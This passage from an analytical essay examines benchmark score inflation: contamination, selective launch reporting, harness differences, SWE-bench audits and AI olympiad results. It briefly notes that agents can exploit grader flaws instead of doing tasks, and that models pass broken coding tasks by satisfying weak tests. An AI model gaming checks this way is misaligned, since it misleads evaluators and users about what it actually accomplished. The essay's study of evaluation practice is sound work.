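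Perhaps 62.7% is too low, rather than 99.9% too high. OpenAI had made that argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but these settings are general features that its customers can use, not tricks for solving puzzles.

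ARC Prize answers that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should succeed even with that harness. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. The higher score is probably more useful for deciding whether to use Astra in OpenAI's products, and the lower one is probably more useful for comparing Astra with a rival.

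Agents can also earn points by exploiting flaws in a grader instead of doing the task.

### Choosing which results to report

The most widely repeated comparison from that launch was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in the opening paragraph of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison, later explained that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large gain, but the mismatched comparison exaggerated it by two-thirds.

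Launch tables often combine results from different sources in this way. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within a few days of one another. Google and Meta disclosed taking many of their competitors' scores from other companies' announcements or from public leaderboards. Marie infers from identical runs of numbers that OpenAI did something similar. He accepts quoting a published score if the test conditions were the same, but objects that a company may tune the set-up carefully for its new model while using an older or less favourable result for a rival.

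The conditions clearly differed in some cases. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Meta reported 68.3% for Opus 5 and Anthropic reported 75.4%. Two figures with the same benchmark name may therefore not be comparable. The discrepancies don't show that Meta was understating a competitor's performance, since its AutomationBench figure for Opus 5 was nearly twice Anthropic's.

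Even under identical test conditions, selective reporting can make each of two models look better than the other. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks with some random error in the scores, each will come out ahead on about ten, and each developer can publish accurate results for only those ten.

### An invented example

The invented numbers below show what happens when a developer prepares its second model for a test more heavily than its first. In this example, a quarter of the benefit of preparation carries over to a held-out test of the same ability.

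| | First model | Second model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Points added by preparation | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Public score | 52 | 64 | 12 |
| Held-out score | 50.5 | 56.5 | 6 |

Ability rises by 4 points, but the public score rises by 12. The held-out test gives a much better estimate of the gain, 6 points, though that is still 50% too high. It also understates the inflation in the second model's public score. The model's score drops from 64 on the public test to 56.5 on the held-out test, a difference of 7.5 points, while the true inflation is 10.

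If preparation had added 2 points both times, the public score would have risen from 52 to 56. That 4-point gain would have been correct, even though each score would have been 2 points too high.

Preparation can also distort rankings, which is a separate problem from inflated scores. Suppose a third model has an ability of 56 and gains only 2 points from preparation. It is the most able of the three, but its public score of 58 is well below the second model's 64. On the held-out test the two would tie at 56.5. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests asking of any benchmark whether the ordering, the level or the construct (the ability the test is supposed to measure) holds up. In this example, the public test gets both the level and the ordering wrong.

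If k is the share of the inflation I that carries over, the held-out score is A + kI, compared with A + I on the public test. With k known, the two scores would give the true ability A. For the second model, with k = 0.25, it is (56.5 − 0.25 × 64)/0.75 = 54. In practice nobody knows k, and it depends on how the developer gained the points. Memorised answers don't help on new questions, so k is close to zero and a held-out test exposes nearly all of the inflation. The part of a variant's score that came from luck also disappears on a retest. But practice carries over almost entirely to new questions of the same type, and so does the advantage of a better harness, unless the tester runs every model in the same one.

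## How much do scores fall on tests that laboratories could not prepare for?

Several groups have tried to measure score inflation by writing held-out versions of public tests and seeing how far each model's score falls. The MathArena project similarly tests models on contest problems soon after the competitions take place.

The fall isn't a pure measure of inflation, though. As before, the public score is A + I and the held-out score is A + kI, with k the share of the inflation that carries over. If the new questions are also harder, by enough to cost the model h points, the fall is

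(A + I) − (A + kI − h) = (1 − k)I + h.

Harder questions therefore make inflation look larger than it is. Testers can bring h close to zero by matching difficulty carefully, but they have little control over k. Chance can also produce a small fall. For a model that gets 80% right on two tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.8 points, so a fall of two or three points in a single model is weak evidence of inflation.

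### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

The best-known early use of this method is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It compared scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set modelled on it. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, had people write the 1,205 new problems without help from any language model.

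The researchers tried to make the new test as hard as GSM8K. Writers matched its mix of shorter and longer problems, counted by the number of steps in the solution, and the researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as the originals. When 19 people were shown sets of four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. The new test was therefore about as hard as the original, or perhaps slightly easier.

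Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them in almost every version and size, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no fall. Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the strongest models' good results. Developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a strong model gains almost nothing from having seen an easy question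 before, which is reassuring about the scores. The same models may still have memorised answers to harder tests.

Contamination seems to have caused only part of the drop. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have seen in training. Models that assigned the questions higher probability also tended to lose more on the copy, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score, without training on the test itself.

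### Remembered contest problems

By then, top models reportedly scored above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for memorization to raise their scores. It can help more on contest problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination in Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They cut off each problem after 60% of its text and asked the model to continue. The table gives the share of problems for which a model reproduced the missing text exactly.

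| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though it saw only part of each question. It reproduced nothing from the two 2025 tests, which came out after the model. This difference is hard to explain unless the older problems were in its training data.

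This contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random, which suggested that a model could learn to reason without being told which answers were right. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards decided by the equivalent of a coin toss. Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose, while Llama's rose little or fell. When they trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen before, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve answers it already remembered. Some of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the format of the test.

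The clean test uses long sums, which are a different kind of problem from the competition mathematics in the contaminated test. The experiment therefore explains an odd training result better than it measures score inflation, and it doesn't show how many points memorization added to Qwen's MATH-500 score. Qwen2.5 also had real ability, since it outperformed Llama on the clean arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues describe its AIME 2025 results as strong.

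Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how this sort of reinforcement learning activates memory-based shortcuts.

### Open and closed models

These two studies found differences between developers, and a 2026 comparison of open and closed models suggests that some kinds of laboratory inflate their scores more than others. Anyone can download the weights of open models, such as Qwen and Llama, while closed models are available only through a developer's service. The comparison covers 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and has about 110 data points.

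It measures delays in months instead of falls in points. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that the open model DeepSeek R1 crossed on its release on 20 January 2025, a delay of about 4.3 months for each threshold.

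If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers count only one. They also reject a threshold if a major model that nobody tested would probably have crossed it first and changed the delay significantly. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements first, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to include a data point it had excluded. They date each delay by the open model's release, because the delay can't be measured until an open model crosses the threshold. The result is an estimate of how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as today's best open one.

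The delay was roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public tests. Both delays were shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and have grown since.

The simplest interpretation is that developers of open models prepare more for public tests, or filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly. If the best closed models gain 2 points a month on a typical benchmark, an open model that looks four months closer to them on public tests than on private ones would have public scores inflated by roughly 8 points more than theirs.

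But the comparison detects only the difference in inflation between open and closed models, so it doesn't show that closed laboratories' scores are sound. Inflation of 8 points for open models and none for closed ones would produce the same result as inflation of 18 and 10 points.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the difference. The researchers warn that developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. On GSM8K, for example, about 70% of the scores came from developers' technical reports. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to developers' servers when it tests closed models. Any advantage from this would go to the closed models and make the delay on private tests look longer than it is.

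Hosting could have the same effect. To keep private questions secret, some testers run open models through outside companies that promise not to retain data, but these companies sometimes run the models with subtle faults that lower their scores. Testers also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed group more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

The private and public benchmarks also test different things. All three tests that the researchers classed as "reasoning" are private, and open models may be worse at that kind of task. GSM1k avoided this problem by closely copying one test. The comparison is broader because it covers 17 tests, but it can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject matter nearly as well. I trust the direction of the result more than the number of months.

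### OpenAI's audits of two software tests

Direct evidence of memorisation in closed models comes from software. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to try to elicit the original human repair. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a repair down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites research in which frontier models reproduced SWE-bench repairs far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark, which suggests that the wide availability of famous open-source code online does not fully explain the recall.

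OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new setting with a particular name, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, but this is only a rough indication of how much contamination added to the score, because some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

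The tasks were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. Among the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair, and 18.8% tested features that the description didn't mention. If about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks reject correct repairs, a perfect programmer who had never seen the accepted repairs would pass the other 418 and score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination raises scores on this benchmark and overly strict tests lower them, so a score of 80% could understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

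Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to how the organisation runs the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16% or so that OpenAI's audit implies. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's later history before a test so that a model cannot look up the fix that human developers wrote.

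OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers identified 249.

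These figures imply that models pass many of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With 249 broken tasks, the minimum rises to 105. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. On other tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

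Weak tests may matter more than OpenAI's audits suggest. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding stronger tests to existing tasks. With these tests, the average success rate fell by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16.5 points on a subset of SWE-bench Pro. Some of the added tests could be too strict, in which case the true effect is smaller. However, a project's maintainers might still reject a repair that passes thorough tests.

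Faulty tasks are a poor explanation for the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because they had the same faults at the start. They could have contributed only if models became better at passing them, by memory, by guessing what the tests required, or by writing repairs that satisfied weak tests. The audit doesn't estimate how much of the 57-point gain came this way.

### Software tasks that models have not seen

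SWE-bench Pro also has private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 276 tasks drawn from start-ups' private code and another 858, held back to check for overfitting later, that resemble the public ones but come from different projects. Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the start-ups' code, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Morph, a software vendor that relays Scale AI's leaderboard, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a 2026 model, at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% (±5.5 points) on the private ones.

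These falls of 5 to 10 points are not a reliable measure of inflation, because Scale AI describes the start-ups' code as harder, and nobody matched its difficulty to the public set as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. Comparing two models on the same pair of sets partly avoids this problem, since the extra difficulty affects both models. GPT-5 lost about 3 points more than Claude Opus 4.1, but with only 276 private tasks, each private score has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

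*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) offers a more informative comparison, using new tasks. The best combination of model and harness solved 22.96% of new tasks from projects that SWE-bench had used, but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Memorised repairs would not help with new tasks, so the gap suggests that models or their harnesses suit the familiar projects better. One likely cause, noted in *SWE-rebench* (2025), is that developers often build and tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench.

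### What a private test can miss

A private test stops a laboratory from training on the questions, but not from buying thousands of tasks very much like them.

Some companies, including Scale AI, both sell training data and run tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that the tasks Scale AI supplies to clients may share patterns with the tasks in its private leaderboards, which would give those clients an artificial advantage even if no test questions leaked. They do not measure how often this happens.

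They propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, while publishing what ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose owner keeps the questions private but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Without such evidence, outsiders have to trust that a private test is good, and SWE-bench shows how many faults can remain even in a public one.

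Truong and colleagues draw on economic theory to support secrecy. In one model they discuss, an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting an employee's results, which gives the employee a reason to spread effort across tasks instead of concentrating on one. This can work better than any fully open scheme, but only under certain conditions, including that the employee dislikes risk. Other models they cite show that secrecy can backfire when the tester misjudges what the people being tested believe about the rules.

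Test questions are also hard to keep private, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer, which could store them. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on such questions, but held back some extra GSM1k problems in case the main set leaked. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing private questions regularly.

None of this deals with bought tasks that merely resemble the test. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and checks their similarity to 93 public datasets, but that check can't cover data that a supplier has sold in confidence. Publishing the test's design may even make the problem worse, because suppliers can see what kind of task to imitate.

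How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. If a laboratory buys thousands of realistic software repairs to train its model, and the model then makes good repairs in private code it has never seen, a software company has little reason to object. The same score would mislead someone who took it as a sign of general ability. The researchers who compared open and closed models suspect that training on benchmark-like tasks also raises scores on private tests, but less than on public ones. They speculate that open models trail closed ones by even more on real work than on private benchmarks, because closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

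## What did the mathematical olympiad results show?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better held-out test than most software benchmarks, because the problems are new every July and graders read the whole proof. A contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most one of the seven points (Epoch AI, 2025). But laboratories can train on decades of earlier problems and use far more computation than an ordinary customer would pay for. The systems behind the AI results from 2024 to 2026 differed widely in both respects.

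### AlphaProof in 2024

Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves only geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the olympiad's rules.

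The systems had advantages that no student gets. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes DeepMind's statement that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, whereas students get two sessions of 4.5 hours. DeepMind also disclosed that AlphaProof kept training during the attempt, on self-generated variations of the contest problems. Training could hardly be more closely targeted at a test, although the system never saw a solution and Lean checked whether its proofs were valid.

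Greg Burnham, who wrote the preview for Epoch AI, cared more about the style of the proofs than about the time. AlphaProof's best result was on Problem 6, which almost no student solved. The task was to prove that any function with one property must also have another. A person would build up general facts about the function, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembled AlphaProof's. The system failed on both combinatorics problems, which Burnham thinks needed more creativity.

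### The gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had scored 35, solving five problems in full. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Neither company said how much computation its model had used.

Google was fairly open about its preparation for the contest. In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, DeepMind said it had trained this version of Gemini on more theorem-proving and problem-solving data. It had also given the model more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems, and general tips on approaching olympiad questions. According to the essay, this was far less preparation than human contestants put in.

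OpenAI's model had no tools. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a thread quoted by Willison that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" but a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. It could still have had a lot of training on mathematics, and Kourabi and Patel's account of its training suggests that it did.

The companies also differed in who marked their answers. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in a post reproduced by Willison that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified Google's result. OpenAI relied on three former olympiad medallists. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a few individual coordinators is quite different from marking through channels that everyone in charge has endorsed.

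The dispute is more about the word "official" than about the score. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who understood them could check them for mistakes, and Burnham reported that the five solutions had no logical gaps.

### How hard were the five problems?

Burnham nevertheless argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little new ability because the set of problems was unlucky. He relied on MOHS, a scale that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, uses to rate the difficulty of olympiad problems.

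| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by grinding |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed to find the right answer |

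An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025 Chen rated five of the problems 25 or less for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating he had given to only two other olympiad problems in that time. The results therefore put the models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50, and earlier systems were already in that range. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May 2025, and the problem that AlphaProof laboriously solved in 2024 was rated 40. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have shown whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, but the 2025 olympiad didn't have one.

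Burnham also read the proofs. Problem 1 concerns sets of lines that cover a triangle of points. A person notices that, in any large enough case, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs work. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture the triangle shrinking. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive whole numbers, and it becomes tractable once the solver takes the obvious step of substituting primes. Problem 6 required a long proof that took abstraction and creativity, and no model even reached the right answer.

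The models' reliability did impress him. They had one submission per problem and produced five complete proofs. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so a model has to judge whether its own argument holds. Many other kinds of work also lack an automatic check, so a model that can judge its own output well would be useful far beyond mathematics.

Burnham's verdict is stricter than the standard he set before the contest. In his preview, he thought it reasonably likely that a language model would solve three problems. He put only a 5% chance on a creative solution or on a language model solving Problem 3 or 6, and wrote that solving either problem would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. Both models solved Problem 3. He can fairly reply that it was much easier than Problem 3 usually is. But no model had done well on the US olympiad in March, and by July two had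 each written five sound proofs. The medals revealed little about creativity, but they showed that language models were getting better at proofs faster than a well-informed observer had expected.

### How much could computation add?

MathArena gave the same six problems to models that were already public. For each answer, a model wrote 32 candidate proofs and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and only the winning proof counted. Burnham estimates that this cost 10 to 100 times as much as generating a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, with 31.6% of the marks, or about 13 out of 42 points. It solved Problem 3 on at least one of four tries and came close on two of the problems rated 15.

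A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts would submit a correct proof about 81% of the time if it had 32 attempts and judged them perfectly. Poor judging would lose most of that gain, and even perfect judging can't help a model that never writes a correct proof. According to MathArena, selection improved scores significantly, but the public models still scored far below gold.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had a model check its own proof, list the faults and revise it, instead of just picking the best of many attempts. With this pipeline and no retraining, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. With best-of-32 selection, the same three models had scored only between 21.4% and 38.1%.

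If that is right, publicly available models already had much of the ability needed for a gold medal but lacked well-organised inference compute. The evidence is less reliable than the official results. GPT-5 came out after the contest, and Burnham noted that an early version of the Gemini result was neither registered in advance nor independently verified. Researchers who build a harness after the problems are public can also tune it to those problems, even unintentionally. And the experiment doesn't show what OpenAI's and Google's experimental models would have scored without their extra thinking time.

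### Shanghai in 2026

At least three companies submitted AI solutions for marking at the 2026 olympiad. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia, as did the social-media company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, for dots-note-3.0. NVIDIA scored 30. It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI entered.

The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to answer by a deadline. RedNote said in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the ban covered hints, edits and choosing among a system's answers. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

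Both perfect scores rest on the companies' own announcements. RedNote says that the organisers marked its proofs. *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that the official process also covered Huawei's proofs, but the news reports quote the companies and not the IMO. NVIDIA's account gives some indirect support, because it confirms that official graders marked AI entries that year. They gave NVIDIA fewer points than its own software had predicted, so the marking was not a formality. The perfect scores are believable, but a published statement from the organisers would be better evidence.

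RedNote's system repeatedly wrote, checked and revised its proofs, much like Huang and Yang's. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), it reasoned in ordinary language with some help from Python programs and did not use Lean. The model was still being tested, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), and the company promised to release it. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that the perfect score came from a branch of the model running in a specially built harness, not from the version the public can download. Neither Huawei nor RedNote disclosed enough for outsiders to compare how much computation they used or how many attempts they made.

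NVIDIA disclosed almost everything about its system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it from three versions of its general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA left one version unchanged and trained the other two for olympiad proofs. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on about 415,000 examples of proofs, corrections and assessments that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, had written for about 15,800 problems. The other learned by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one to three of four attempts.

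During the contest, the three versions wrote 384 proofs of each problem. The two specialists each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the best candidates and tried again. This took about 4,800 processor-hours, equivalent to running about 530 of NVIDIA's high-end processors for the full nine hours. The system got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

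More time would have helped the system a little. After almost eight and a half hours on Problem 6, it found a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points out of 7. Its result on Problem 3 did not improve.

Others tested AI systems on the 2026 problems outside the official process. Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. Moshkov and colleagues found that automated marking can be too generous. Their own software and a separate jury of three rival models both put NVIDIA's total at about 32, two points too high, because they gave too many points on Problems 3 and 6. On a set of practice problems, one of the 25 proofs that NVIDIA's panel had accepted unanimously was wrong.

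The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test. Its researchers gave the problems to five models in several harnesses, including each developer's own coding agent and the researchers' own product, AutoFyn. A proof got 7 points if it was complete and nothing if any essential step was missing. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both agent harnesses. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, scored 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which put it above the gold threshold of 29 with no change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

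AutoFyn's makers want their harness to look good, but their figure for GLM 5.2 in its ordinary agent has independent support. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), from another company that sells a coding agent, reports that the same model scored 21 points, though the graders were models.

These results answer part of Burnham's complaint about 2025. NVIDIA's system failed to solve two problems on the 2026 paper, and the weaker models in the AutoFyn test also failed on one of them, Problem 3, yet some systems solved both. There is also weak evidence of originality. A Chinese olympiad medallist quoted by 机器之心 said that people usually turned Problem 3, a two-player game, into a question about networks, while RedNote's model found a short proof by induction. But this is only one proof, and the article praising it is generally flattering to RedNote.

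### What mathematicians objected to

The grader who disputed the official status of the 2025 marks also warned that the exam changes so much from year to year that an exact comparison of AI models over time is essentially impossible. The medal thresholds make comparison even harder. AlphaProof and its partner solved four problems in 2024 and missed gold by a point. NVIDIA's system also solved four problems in 2026, but it scored two points on the others and won gold. In 2025, five solved problems were only just enough for gold. The thresholds depend on how the students did, and as Burnham noted in his preview, people and machines find different problems hard.

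The grader recommended a post by the prominent mathematician Terence Tao about comparing machines with students. Tao imagined a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the whole team work together and submits only the best attempt. Students who would ordinarily miss a bronze medal might then win gold. He concluded that results cannot be compared fairly when the laboratories choose their own test conditions.

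The 2026 rules dealt with some of this by setting a deadline and forbidding people to choose among answers, but a system could still choose among its own. NVIDIA's system made 384 attempts per problem and used an internal panel to select one. This resembles Tao's cooperating team, except that every member is a copy of one of three models.

Burnham replies to the complaint about time that the interesting question is whether a machine can solve such problems at all, since engineers can usually make it faster later. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know what AI can do, but it doesn't help someone compare two laboratories, or a machine with a student. For those comparisons, a test like AutoFyn's, which keeps the problems and the harness fixed, is more informative than a medal.

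### Were the winning models general?

AlphaProof only does mathematics, so its silver medal was not evidence about AI in general. The claim made for the 2025 models was stronger, because a gold medal won by a general-purpose model without special preparation would also be evidence about its reasoning on other tasks.

OpenAI's results at two programming contests later that summer give some support to the claim. OpenAI reported a gold-level score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. The score would have placed sixth among the human contestants. It also reported solving all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. In both cases, OpenAI said it had used a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained for the contest. GPT-5, which was already on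 sale, solved 11 of the ICPC problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest.

So the ability was not confined to mathematics, and most of the ICPC result came from a released product. But programming contests are about the closest thing to mathematics contests. Both have short, self-contained problems with clear criteria for success, and both have large archives of past questions. A model trained like Sutskever's first student, who practised for 10,000 hours, would do well at either. Only OpenAI knows what it trained its models on, and a model "not trained for the IOI" could still have been trained on thousands of similar problems.

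By the summer of 2026, released products could perform at olympiad level. Claude Fable 5, a general model that people use for office work and programming, solved the whole olympiad paper in an ordinary coding agent. A laboratory therefore no longer needs a separate system for the olympiad to get an olympiad score. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's 2025 methods carried over to released products, since OpenAI has not published them and Fable 5 comes from a competitor.

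NVIDIA's experiments give the best measure of how much special training adds. Moshkov and colleagues used the same search procedure to run each version of the model on 30 olympiad-level problems, worth a total of 210 points. The first two columns below count only problems on which the system accepted one of its own proofs, and the last counts its best proof on every problem.

| Version | After one round | After eight rounds | Best proof on every problem |
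|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the score after one round, but its advantage had almost disappeared by the end. Reinforcement learning still led by 18 points, or about 9% of the maximum. Repeated checking and revision therefore improved the general model's score far more than either kind of special training did. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the general model, because NVIDIA chose the problems after a trial run of that model and deliberately included ten that it had failed to solve. A jury of models marked the answers, so small differences deserve little weight.

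These results are mixed evidence for the worry that headline benchmarks distort the measure of AI progress. A model trained specially for the olympiad seems to score only modestly higher than the same laboratory's general model, at least when both can search for hours. But the general model's score also depends heavily on that search, so a customer who asks it one question will get results much closer to those in the first column. NVIDIA tested the two specialists only on olympiad-style proofs, so its experiments don't show whether the extra training made them better or worse at anything else.

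## Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

University researchers have studied whether training on contest problems improves other abilities. They trained small open models on mathematics, then tested them on science, programming, following instructions and other tasks.

### One model, trained in two ways

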